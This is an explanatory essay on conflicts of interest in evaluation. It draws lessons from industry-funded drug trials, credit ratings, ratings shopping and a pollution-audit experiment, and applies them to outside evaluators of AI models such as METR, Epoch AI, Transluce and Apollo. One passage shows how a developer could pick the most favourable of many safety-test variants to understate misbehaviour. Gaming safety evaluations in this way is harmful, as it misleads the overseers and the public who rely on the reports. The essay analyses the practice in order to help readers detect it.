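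*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed company-funded trials comparing newer antipsychotics. The trials reached contradictory conclusions about which drug was better, depending on which company had paid. The three drugs in the title can't each be better than the next in a circle, at least not for the same patients at the same doses, so some of these conclusions must have been misleading.

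Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, found a similar pattern in 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug. In each trial they called one drug the test drug, usually the newer statin. Among the 95 trials that declared industry funding, the odds of a significant result for the test drug were about 20 times as high when its own maker had funded the trial, and the odds of a conclusion favouring it were about 35 times as high.

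These numbers look more extreme than they are because they compare odds, not probabilities. If a test drug won 30% of the trials that other companies funded, its odds would be 3 to 7. Odds 20 times as high are 60 to 7, a probability of about 90%, so the drug would win three times as often. The estimate is also very uncertain, and the margin of error for the first figure runs from about 4 to 93. Even the low end is a large effect, though. Industry funded every trial in the comparison, and the results differed according to which company had paid.

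Selective publication could produce this pattern, but so could the choice of dose. Bero and colleagues cite a review of 42 statin trials, which found that almost all compared doses of unequal strength. Suppose two statins are equally good. One company tests 40 milligrams of its own drug against 20 milligrams of the rival, and the other company does the reverse. Both measure cholesterol accurately, and each reports that its own drug lowers it more. The reports are true of the doses tested, but a doctor can't use them to choose between the drugs.

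A company can also test its drug against a weak alternative. The company that sold fluconazole, a treatment for fungal infections, compared it with amphotericin B taken by mouth, a form the body absorbs poorly.

The choice of patients can have the same effect. Oostrom gives the example of St John's wort, a herbal remedy. In 1996 an analysis with no company sponsor concluded that it worked for mild to moderate depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later funded a trial which concluded that it didn't work for major depression. Critics replied that many of the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the remedy's strongest supporters didn't think it would help such patients. Both conclusions may have been correct for the patients studied.

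Dose explains little of the sponsorship effect in Oostrom's trials, though it seems to matter much more for statins. Oostrom suggests that it is hard to know in advance what will favour a psychiatric drug. Companies can deliberately bias a trial only if they know which way a design change will move the result. A higher dose of a statin predictably lowers cholesterol further, but a company designing an antidepressant trial has no similarly reliable way to improve its result.

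### What changed after preregistration

Preregistration means publicly recording a study's plan and main measure before the results are known. From July 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless the researchers had registered them before enrolling any patients. A registered trial leaves a public record even if its results are never published, and anyone can compare the published article with the original plan.

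Oostrom estimates that the sponsorship effect shrank after the change, from 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 in those published later. The effect was roughly zero among registered trials, compared with 0.19 among unregistered ones, but this comparison is less certain because only 12% of the trials were registered.

Preregistration probably helped, but other things changed at the same time. A 2007 American law required companies to report the results of many trials, and Turner and colleagues point out that lawsuits and bad publicity had made it riskier for makers of antidepressants to hide failures. The new rules were also poorly enforced. By 2021 the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law, but it had collected none. Many journals kept publishing trials that researchers had registered late or not at all.

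Preregistration also can't make a comparison fair. A company can register a trial of its own drug at a high dose against a rival drug at a low dose, follow the plan exactly and publish every result.

Company-funded trials still usually favour the sponsor. Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) examined 600 trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Of these, 409 had some industry funding, and 364 of those (89%) reached conclusions that favoured the sponsor's treatment. The figure was 92% when industry was the only funder and 80% when it shared the cost.

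Without independent trials of the same treatments, nobody can tell how much of the 89% is due to sponsorship. Trials of treatments that work attract more citations, so the most cited trials include a higher proportion of successes than trials overall. Companies may also drop weak drugs before testing them in a large trial. About a fifth of the 600 trials had no comparison group, and nearly all the industry-funded trials among them favoured the sponsor.

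The companies had published the full plan for 92% of the trials they alone funded, compared with 72% of the other trials. But the raw data were already available to outsiders for only one of those 303 company trials. Outsiders could usually check whether the researchers had followed their plan, but could almost never redo the analysis.

### What carries over to AI

The size of the sponsorship effect doesn't carry over to AI research. The effect was about half the size of a typical lead in trials of psychiatric drugs, mostly from before preregistration was common, which is no reason to halve an AI developer's figures. The ways sponsors affected results are more likely to carry over, because none of them depends on anything specific to medicine. An AI company can publish its good results and withhold the rest, or compare its new model with a rival run on a weaker setting.

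Some of these practices would be harder to detect in AI research. Turner's group could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had a file on each one. AI developers mostly don't have to register their tests or send all the results to a regulator. An outside evaluator with access like an employee's, such as METR at Anthropic, may see some unpublished results, but readers have no full list to compare with a system card.

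AI researchers also have more freedom than drug researchers in what they measure. About 85% of the antidepressant trials in Oostrom's collection used the same depression scale. There is no equivalent scale for cheating by AI agents, so a company has more results to choose from, and readers have more trouble noticing selective reporting.

AI models also change, whereas Prozac is the same molecule in every trial, whoever funds it. A developer may have changed or replaced a model before anyone repeats a test. If an outsider gets a worse result than the developer did, the developer can often say, perhaps correctly, that the outsider tested something slightly different.

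AI tests are much cheaper to check than drug trials. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, so few people can afford to repeat one, but anyone with access to a model and the test items can repeat many AI tests in a day. Readers who distrust an AI benchmark result can therefore sometimes rerun the test, rather than having to argue about what the company might have done, as readers of a drug trial must.

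But low costs also help the publisher. A drug company that wants five chances at a favourable result has to pay for five trials, while an AI laboratory can try fifty versions of a prompt in an afternoon and see at once which ones make its model look best. AI developers are therefore more like the statin makers than the antidepressant makers, since they can find out whether a test favours their model before they settle on it. Test design may matter more in AI than it did in Oostrom's trials, although the drug evidence cannot show that it does.

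Researchers could measure the sponsorship effect in AI by copying Oostrom's method. They would collect tests that compared the same versions of two models on the same benchmark, some run by each developer and some by outsiders, and check whether each model did better in its own developer's tests. They would need many such comparisons with recorded settings, and developers would have to keep old versions available long enough for outsiders to test them.

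## What happens when the rated party picks and pays the rater: credit ratings and audits

An AI developer that tests its own model is in much the same position as a drug company that pays for a trial of its own product. A developer that hires an outside evaluator is more like a company that wants to borrow money and pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Economists have studied that arrangement for decades, and they have run an experiment on how to improve it in the related case of pollution audits.

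A credit rating is a grade that expresses an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P's grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB, BB and B, down to D for a debt already in default. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into smaller steps called notches, so BBB+ is one notch above BBB. Bonds rated BBB− or above count as investment grade. A better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. Regulators also use ratings to decide how much money banks and insurers must set aside against losses, so a high rating can let these investors set aside less even if they don't believe the rating.

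### When issuers began to pay

Rating agencies used to charge investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the organisations that borrow by selling bonds, in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. This arrangement is called issuer-pays.

The four-year gap lets researchers measure the effect of the change. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. A change in the economy or in the bonds would have affected Moody's ratings too, so it can't explain why the difference disappeared.

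The average rise was small, at about 20% of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it reduced the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit, and so had more to gain from a better grade. This is what one would expect if the fees were influencing the ratings.

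Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same two switches and offered a more favourable explanation. An issuer is more likely to share private information with an agency it has a contract with. If some of that information is good news, ratings will rise because the agency knows more. Bonsall found that when issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic, the companies they rated went on to earn higher profits. Issuer-paid agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, compared with investor-paid agencies.

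Bonsall accepts that the ratings rose but disputes the reason, attributing the rise to better information. That explains the improved predictions well, but it doesn't explain so easily why the rise depended on the size of the fee, unless the issuers that paid most also shared the most information. Both explanations may be partly right, because an agency could learn more about every borrower and still be slightly generous to the clients that pay it most.

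More recent evidence suggests that the fees do matter. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) looked at debts whose interest rate rises if the borrower's rating falls. Agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade a borrower when doing so would raise its costs, especially if the borrower was one of their most profitable clients. Herpfer and Maturana found that borrowers hiding information didn't explain this. The banks that made the loans priced in the conflict of interest, and they more often sold the most affected loans to investors who priced it in less.

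### Access and independence

Bonsall's findings matter for AI because outside evaluators face the same trade-off between access and independence. METR's team at Anthropic can see things that a university group can't, but Anthropic had to agree to that access. An evaluator that needs nothing from a developer can criticise it freely, but may be able to test only the released product.

The more independent rater isn't always the better one. Suppose one rater has inside access and rates bonds 0.3 notches too high on average, with a random error of 0.5 notches (standard deviation). A second rater has no inside access and no bias, but has a random error of 1 notch. The first rater's typical error is √(0.3² + 0.5²), or about 0.58 notches, compared with 1 notch for the second. Someone who wants to know about a single bond should therefore prefer the first rater, despite its bias.

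The second rater is more useful, however, to someone who wants to know whether borrowers in general are becoming riskier. Random errors mostly cancel out over 100 ratings, so the second rater's average will typically be wrong by only 0.1 notches. The first rater's average will still be wrong by about 0.3, because averaging doesn't remove a bias. Similarly, an evaluator with inside access may be the better guide to one model's faults, while an evaluator without it may give a better picture of a whole industry.

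### Mortgage securities before 2008

Conflicts of interest did more damage in the market for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make a CDO, a bank pools many debts, such as bonds backed by home loans, and sells claims on the payments in layers called tranches. Investors in the top tranche get paid first and those in the bottom tranche take the first losses, so the top tranche can be much safer than the average debt in the pool. Investors pay more for a tranche rated AAA, so the seller wants that tranche to be as large as the rating agency will allow.

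Most CDO notes issued before mid-2007 had AAA ratings, but after losses began, the agencies downgraded them on a huge scale in 2008 and 2009. *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, by staff of the official US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, reviews Moody's rating models and the later downgrades.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) used one leading agency's data on 916 CDOs to compare the share of each CDO that the agency's own model would have graded AAA with the share that actually received that grade. In Griffin and Tang's 2009 draft, the actual share was 12.1 percentage points larger on average, and 84% of the adjustments were upward. The agency added the most to the CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model. In the lowest fifth, the AAA share was 42.6% under the model and 69.4% in the actual ratings.

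Griffin and Tang found that neither the experience of a CDO's manager nor protections such as insurance explained the adjustments. Either could have been a good reason for an analyst to overrule the model. The agency also later downgraded the CDOs with the largest adjustments more severely than the others. If the adjustments had reflected real knowledge, those CDOs should have held up as well as the rest.

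The agency also departed from its published standard for how often AAA tranches should default. Only 1.4% of the AAA tranches issued up to March 2007 met that standard, and most met only the AA standard. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standard, the tranches it rated AAA would have been rated BBB on average.

The banks that put CDOs together had several ways to push for a higher rating. The agencies let them use the rating software for free, so the banks often knew the likely result before they applied. They could argue with the analysts about assumptions, and if they still disagreed, they could pay a small fee to cancel the contract and go to another agency.

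None of this proves that any analyst knowingly gave a false rating. S&P's president told Congress that regulators had found no evidence that the firm had lowered its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang note that an official review of more than two million emails turned up only a few embarrassing ones. The agencies may also have made honest mistakes, such as underestimating how many home loans could default at once, which would have made even the unadjusted ratings too high. The conflict of interest therefore explains only part of the failure.

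Payment by issuers doesn't explain the timing of ratings inflation, since issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that the growing complexity of the rated assets triggered it. Their explanation works even if every agency is unbiased, as long as issuers can shop for ratings.

### How honest raters can produce inflated ratings

Ratings shopping means getting several assessments and using only the most favourable. Suppose a bond deserves a BBB, and three agencies honestly rate it BBB−, BBB and BBB+. The issuer publishes only the BBB+, so investors see a rating one notch too high.

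The average inflation depends on how much the agencies' errors vary. Suppose the three errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one notch. The difference between any two errors then has a standard deviation of √2 notches, and its average absolute value is √2 × √(2/π), or about 1.13 notches.

The three agencies form three pairs, so the three differences add up to about 3.39 notches on average. This sum counts the distance from the lowest rating to the highest twice, once directly and once as two steps through the middle rating, so that distance averages half of 3.39, or about 1.69 notches. Errors above and below the truth are equally likely, so the highest rating is on average half that distance above the truth. The published rating is therefore inflated by about 0.85 notches, although no agency has cheated. It will be too high seven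 times out of eight, since it is too low only if all three agencies err downwards.

The general rule for the best of N assessments is that the expected inflation equals σ × m(N), where σ is the standard deviation of a single assessment's error and

m(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx.

Here φ(x) is the standard normal density at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that an error falls below x. The formula works because the best of N errors equals x when one error equals x and the other N − 1 are lower. The inflation grows with N, but more and more slowly, and m(N) never exceeds √(2 ln N).

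| Assessments obtained | Expected inflation when only the best is published, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Rating inflation is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the agencies' errors, so it is larger for complex securities, on which agencies differ more. If σ is 0.2 notches for a simple bond, an issuer that picks the highest of three ratings gains 0.17 notches on average. If σ is 2 notches for a complicated CDO, the issuer gains 1.7. Shared errors reduce the inflation, because an issuer gains nothing by choosing between agencies that have made the same mistake. When σ is one notch, a correlation of 0.5 between errors reduces the inflation from three agencies from 0.85 to 0.60 notches.

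The same arithmetic applies to an AI laboratory that tries many versions of a test. Suppose the reasonable versions of a safety test give misbehaviour rates that average 6%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A laboratory that tries 50 independent versions and publishes only the lowest rate will report about 1.5%. A reader who knows there were 50 versions can roughly correct for this.

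Ratings shopping also gives raters a reason to stop being honest. With three equally honest agencies, each gives the most favourable rating a third of the time. If one adds half a notch to all its ratings, it will give the most favourable rating about 48% of the time. The other two then lose business unless they do the same.

Something like this seems to have happened with CDOs. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that tranches that both Moody's and S&P graded AAA defaulted more often than tranches with only one rating. If shopping had been the whole problem, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer, because the seller had not hidden the other agency's opinion. They also found that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. Hiring a second rater is therefore a weak safeguard if both raters are competing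 for the same client.

### Private ratings and investors who want a high grade

Recent evidence from American life insurers suggests that making investors pay for ratings again, instead of issuers, isn't always enough to fix the problem.

Insurers must hold capital as a cushion against possible losses on their bonds, and lower-rated bonds require more of it. In 2021 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates insurance regulation across US states, replaced its 6 broad risk categories with 20 narrower ones. Insurers had previously held capital worth 4.46% of a bond's value for both BB+ and BB− bonds. The new requirement was 3.151% for BB+ and 6.017% for BB−. An insurer with $100 million of bonds now needed almost $2.9 million less capital if they were rated BB+ rather than BB−.

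Meanwhile, insurers were buying more bonds with private letter ratings, which agencies disclose only to the party that pays or to a small group. Regulators treat these ratings the same as public ones when they work out how much capital an insurer needs. Between 2018 and 2025, life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion to $481 billion, or about 12% of their bond portfolios.

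Three researchers at Columbia Business School examined these holdings. The school's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) reports their conclusion that private ratings are more inflated and less accurate than public ones. Institutional Investor reported that insurers were twice as likely to write down a privately rated bond as a publicly rated one with the same grade, yet agencies downgraded privately rated bonds less often. It also reported the researchers' estimate that insurers would need up to $4.5 billion more capital if regulators treated the two kinds of bond alike.

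Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026) objected on behalf of KBRA, a rating agency, that a write-down is an accounting decision, not a default, and that the study counted tiny and huge write-downs equally. The study also inferred the inflation indirectly, then applied a two-notch correction to every privately rated bond, although the strongest evidence came from bonds below investment grade, about a tenth of the total. Cox and colleagues estimated the extra capital at about $4 billion, or roughly 0.5% of what the industry already holds.

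KBRA has a lot to lose in this argument, since Private Equity Wire names it as one of the main providers of private ratings, but some of its objections are good. Converting write-downs into notches and then into dollars does require strong assumptions. The 0.5% figure is less reassuring because it is an industry average, and the Columbia researchers worry that private ratings are concentrated among the largest insurers with the riskiest bonds. A small effect on total capital also doesn't show that the ratings are accurate.

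In September 2026, Drexler and Polacek, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, published *Market Knows Best*, a study that avoids some of these problems. They counted the bonds that fell into the regulator's lowest category, for debts in or close to default. Privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to end up there than comparable publicly rated ones, which corresponds to about one notch of rating inflation, though this result is only weakly significant. For investment-grade bonds, the gap was 1.3 percentage points, or about three notches, and the evidence was stronger.

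Both estimates are based on only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds. They also conflict with KBRA's reading of the Columbia study, because Drexler and Polacek found inflated ratings among the safer grades and almost none among the riskier ones. Both studies found that private ratings are too generous on average, but they differ on which ratings are inflated.

Drexler and Polacek also found that privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than public bonds with the same grade. They attribute about 0.47 points of that gap to the privately rated bonds being harder to sell, which buyers want to be compensated for. Ratings measure only the risk of default, so that part of the gap doesn't reflect inflated ratings.

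The higher interest also suggests that buyers saw the extra risk despite the private ratings. Among bonds that paid similar interest, the privately rated ones were no more likely to default. Insurers were earning extra interest for extra risk while holding too little capital against that risk. If the bonds default, policyholders could bear some of the cost.

In Drexler and Polacek's account, the insurers paid for these ratings themselves. KBRA discloses that issuers and underwriters pay it as well as insurers, so insurers may not have paid for every private rating. Earlier research had found that ratings paid for by investors were stricter, because those investors wanted to be warned of risks. But life insurers wanted lower capital requirements, and the large insurers whose requirements the reform raised most turned most to private ratings. So it matters who benefits from a high rating, as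 well as who pays for it. A bank that has already bought a chatbot and needs a safety report for its regulator may pay the evaluator itself and still hope for a favourable result.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Studies of credit ratings have to rely on changes that weren't made for research, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised experiment in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

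The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and lasted two years. About half stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
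- In the second year they linked auditors' pay to accuracy, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at factories under the old system. For one common air pollutant, auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit, and 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings under the old system falsely placed a factory within the limit.

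The reform cut such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the factories under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better auditors joining the scheme. The old system already had rules against dishonesty, including a limit of three years in a row with the same client and the threat of losing a licence, but they hadn't stopped the false reports.

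The factories also cut their pollution by 28% once the audits were more accurate, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, and the share of factories within the limits barely changed.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which ones mattered. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had an effect, though other things might have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, even with occasional rechecks. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, with factories paying a fixed price.

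### What outside evaluation of AI has today

Outside evaluation of AI has few of these features, and mostly in a weaker form.

| Feature of the Gujarat reform | Outside evaluation of AI |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | No. Developers generally choose which evaluators to work with before release |
| Payment from a central fund | Partly. Philanthropies fund some evaluators, but Anthropic has said it will pay Accenture itself |
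| A flat fee that doesn't depend on the result | Voluntary. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks for this where evaluators work inside a company |
| Unannounced rechecks of a random sample | No known equivalent, though outsiders repeat some tests on released models |
| Pay linked to accuracy | No known example |

Rechecks would probably be the easiest feature to copy, because repeating an AI test is cheap. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model, with the same settings. The engineers who did the rechecks in Gujarat came from colleges that weren't allowed to audit those factories themselves, so they had no clients to please. An AI scheme would need a similar rule, because evaluators who hope for work from the same developer might judge each other's results leniently.

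Paying for accuracy would be harder to copy for AI tests. The engineers could measure the same pollutant in the same place and treat their reading as the truth. Rerunning an AI test can reveal made-up or careless results, but it can't show whether the test was a good measure of deception. Random assignment would also be difficult, because only a few organisations can test the most capable models, and some of them specialise in particular risks.

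Requiring companies to let auditors in, as Gujarat did with factories, may ease the trade-off between access and independence. The regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity if it submitted no report. Enforcement was imperfect, and about 30% of the factories in the experiment submitted no report in a given year. But auditors didn't have to earn access by pleasing factory owners, as AI evaluators may have to with developers.

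## Establish who made, paid for and staffed the study

The first step in weighing a published finding is to find out who did the work, who paid for it and what those people stand to gain, because readers can't judge which way an interest might push a result without knowing whose interest it is. This often takes only a few minutes, and readers can do it even though they can't assign the evaluator at random or pay the fee from a central fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

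*Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal based on 28 earlier works about AI evaluation, recommends that evaluation reports state who the auditor is and what resources and access they had. Until reports routinely do this, readers have to look in several places for this information. The table starts with the ties that are usually easiest to find.

| What to find | Where to look | If nothing is there |
|---|---|---|
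| The authors' employers | Title page, list of contributors | Treat an unsigned report as the publisher's own work |
| A related product | The website of each author's employer | Search for the employer's name with the subject of the study |
| The funder | Acknowledgements, or a disclaimer in the opening pages | Check the publisher's general list of funders, then count the funder as unknown |
| Payments in kind, such as computing credits or early access | Description of methods, acknowledgements | If the model was unreleased, assume the developer gave access |
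| Recent and prospective jobs | Statement of competing interests, authors' CVs | Assume little, because many reports follow no rule on this |
| The funder's own holdings | News of investments, the funder's website | Expect this, because studies rarely mention it |

### The authors' employers and their products

In April 2025 a research centre at the MIT Sloan School of Management published a working paper about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of the 2,811 attacks it covered to criminals who use AI.

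Two of the four authors listed on the title page had positions at MIT. The other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company that one of them had co-founded. Much of the publicity mentioned only the university. Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware* noted that MIT Sloan had repeated the 80% figure in the title of a blog post, and the news site Mugglehead called the paper "the top-ranking school's research". Someone who read only the coverage could easily have missed that the claim also came from a security vendor.

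Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, pointed out that Safe Security sold an AI product for the problem the paper described. He also wrote that Siegel, who led the work and directs the MIT centre, sat on the company's advisory board, and that the paper didn't disclose this. The paper's table of contents lists no section on funding or competing interests.

The number was very weak. Siegel and colleagues attributed 2,272 attacks to criminals who use AI. This is exactly the total for the eight gangs in their table, so they counted every attack by those gangs, whether or not it involved AI. LockBit accounts for 815 of the attacks, so if they were wrong that LockBit uses AI, the share would fall from 81% to 52%. The paper's summary contains the stronger claim that AI "drives" 80% of attacks.

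*MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont, who responds to ransomware attacks for a living, as saying that most break-ins still start with stolen passwords or unpatched equipment. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT Sloan then took the paper down and said a revised version was being prepared, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

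Journalists had reason to read how the authors had counted before repeating the result, because the title page showed Safe Security's involvement. That involvement didn't make the number wrong. Security companies often have the best records of attacks, and a university may need a company's help to study them. A paper with authors from both a university and a company is best described as the work of both.

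### The funder, and when readers learn of it

A good disclosure is hard to miss. The British defence think tank RUSI published *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), which discusses how outsiders can safely get access to the most capable models. RUSI states in a disclaimer in the opening pages that Google, which develops such models, supported the project. Someone who reads only a news summary of the report may not learn this.

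In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Readers learned who funded it much later. Epoch AI kept the problems private "so that AI companies can't train against it", according to a news article from that month quoted in the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems. The previous best score was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI updated its paper around the same time to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. For about six weeks before that, readers had no way of knowing that an AI developer had paid for it.

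The acknowledgement still left out the most important facts, which Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see both the problems and the solutions, except that it would not get the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any model on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

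More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and many of them didn't know who was paying. According to the post that raised the issue, contributors still didn't know even after the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that this was a mistake and that the contract had prevented the institute from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. In its later statement, Epoch AI said it had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly but could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true, but the second makes Epoch AI more responsible for what contributors didn't know.

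According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch AI tested o3 when OpenAI released it in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%.

The gap between the scores could have arisen even if OpenAI did not train o3 on the answers. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have let its model use more computing power, and Epoch AI used a larger set of problems. Still, OpenAI's access to the solutions gave readers a reason to wait for an independent test, and the lower score is the better guide to the model people could use.

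Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsorship publicly without being asked. OpenAI has since commissioned a harder set of problems. For other benchmarks, readers should find out who owns the questions and who can see the answers, as well as who paid. They should also check the latest version of a paper, because its authors may have added a disclosure after the press covered the result.

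### What a missing statement means

If a paper has no disclosure statement, the authors may have had nothing to declare, or nobody may have required them to declare anything. How much a reader can infer from the missing statement depends on how reliably people with commercial ties disclose them.

Suppose 40 out of 100 evaluators have a tie to the company whose model they test. Under a strict rule, 90% of those with a tie disclose it. That leaves 64 evaluators who disclose nothing, and only 4 of them, or about 6%, have a tie. Without a rule, perhaps only 20% of those with a tie disclose it. Then 92 evaluators disclose nothing, and 32 of them, or 35%, have a tie. In the second case, a reader learns almost nothing from the lack of a disclosure, since the chance of a tie was already 40%.

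Working papers and company blogs are usually closer to the second case, because no journal checks them. Even a journal's rules don't guarantee full disclosure, as the undeclared industry ties in social media research show.

If a report has no statement, the right entry in a reader's notes is "unknown", not "none". A missing statement isn't evidence that the authors are hiding something.

### Working through a disclosure

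Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* (last updated on 3 November 2026) that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. These were all unrestricted donations, meaning the donors didn't tie them to particular work. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and says it has carried out no paid evaluations.

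Transluce takes no money from AI companies, but at least 38% of its revenue came from people who work for two of them. The second fact is more useful, because employees of AI companies often own shares in their employer and gain when it does well. If Anthropic's employees all stopped giving, Transluce would have to replace about a third of its income.

How much influence this gives any one donor depends on how many donors there are, which the policy doesn't specify. Suppose Transluce's revenue was $10 million, so that Anthropic employees gave $3.2 million. If one person gave all of it, Transluce would have a strong reason to keep that person happy. It would have much less reason to please any one donor if 80 people gave $40,000 each.

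A donation from an employee is a weaker tie to the company than a payment of the same size from the company itself. An engineer may give money to an outside evaluator because they worry about what their employer is building, and may want the evaluator to be tough. Anthropic also can't withdraw its employees' donations, though it could presumably let its staff know it disapproves.

At least 38% of Transluce's revenue is linked to the fortunes of AI companies. The share could be higher because Transluce counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. The 32% would exclude a donation from an outside investor, or from someone who left Anthropic with a large shareholding a week earlier. The policy doesn't break down the other 62% of revenue.

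Transluce seems to have a real but indirect tie to both companies, and a much larger one to Anthropic. The tie matters most when Transluce compares Anthropic's models with those of rivals. The figures are for 2025, so the mix of funding behind a report published in late 2026 may be different. It would be unfair to trust Transluce less than an evaluator that publishes no percentages, because that evaluator could depend on AI money less, or much more.

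### Payments in kind

Transluce may accept computing credits from developers and promises to disclose them in the research that uses them. Such credits save an evaluator money without appearing as income, so an evaluator can truthfully say it took no payment and still leave them out.

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, mostly for data analysis. Developers charge for model use by the token, which is a unit of text.

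The access was probably worth more to METR than the tokens. Its staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data that no outsider could buy. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that works inside a company can meet the financial part of this standard, but it will always depend on the company for access. Anthropic could also redact the report, which raises the separate question of who controls publication.

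Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described METR as "an independent monitoring group". The label is fair if it means that Anthropic neither owns nor pays METR, but readers learn nothing from it about the free tokens, the access or personal relationships.

METR has disclosed some of those relationships itself. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes a METR report saying that some of METR's staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties, such as having lived with or dated someone at the client, would have to step aside.

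The comparison sets a sensible standard, but accountancy firms can usually replace a conflicted auditor with someone equally qualified. Far fewer people can evaluate the most capable AI models, and many of them know each other. The shortage helps explain METR's ties, but it doesn't make them harmless.

Apollo Research, another evaluator, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in an organisation out of that organisation's evaluation.

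A fee is visible, and an evaluator that charges one owes no favours for free help. But like a credit rating agency, it then has a reason to please the client that pays it. Apollo's website also advertises a product called Watcher, so a reader should check whether a particular Apollo finding would help sell it.

### What the AEF-1 standard asks

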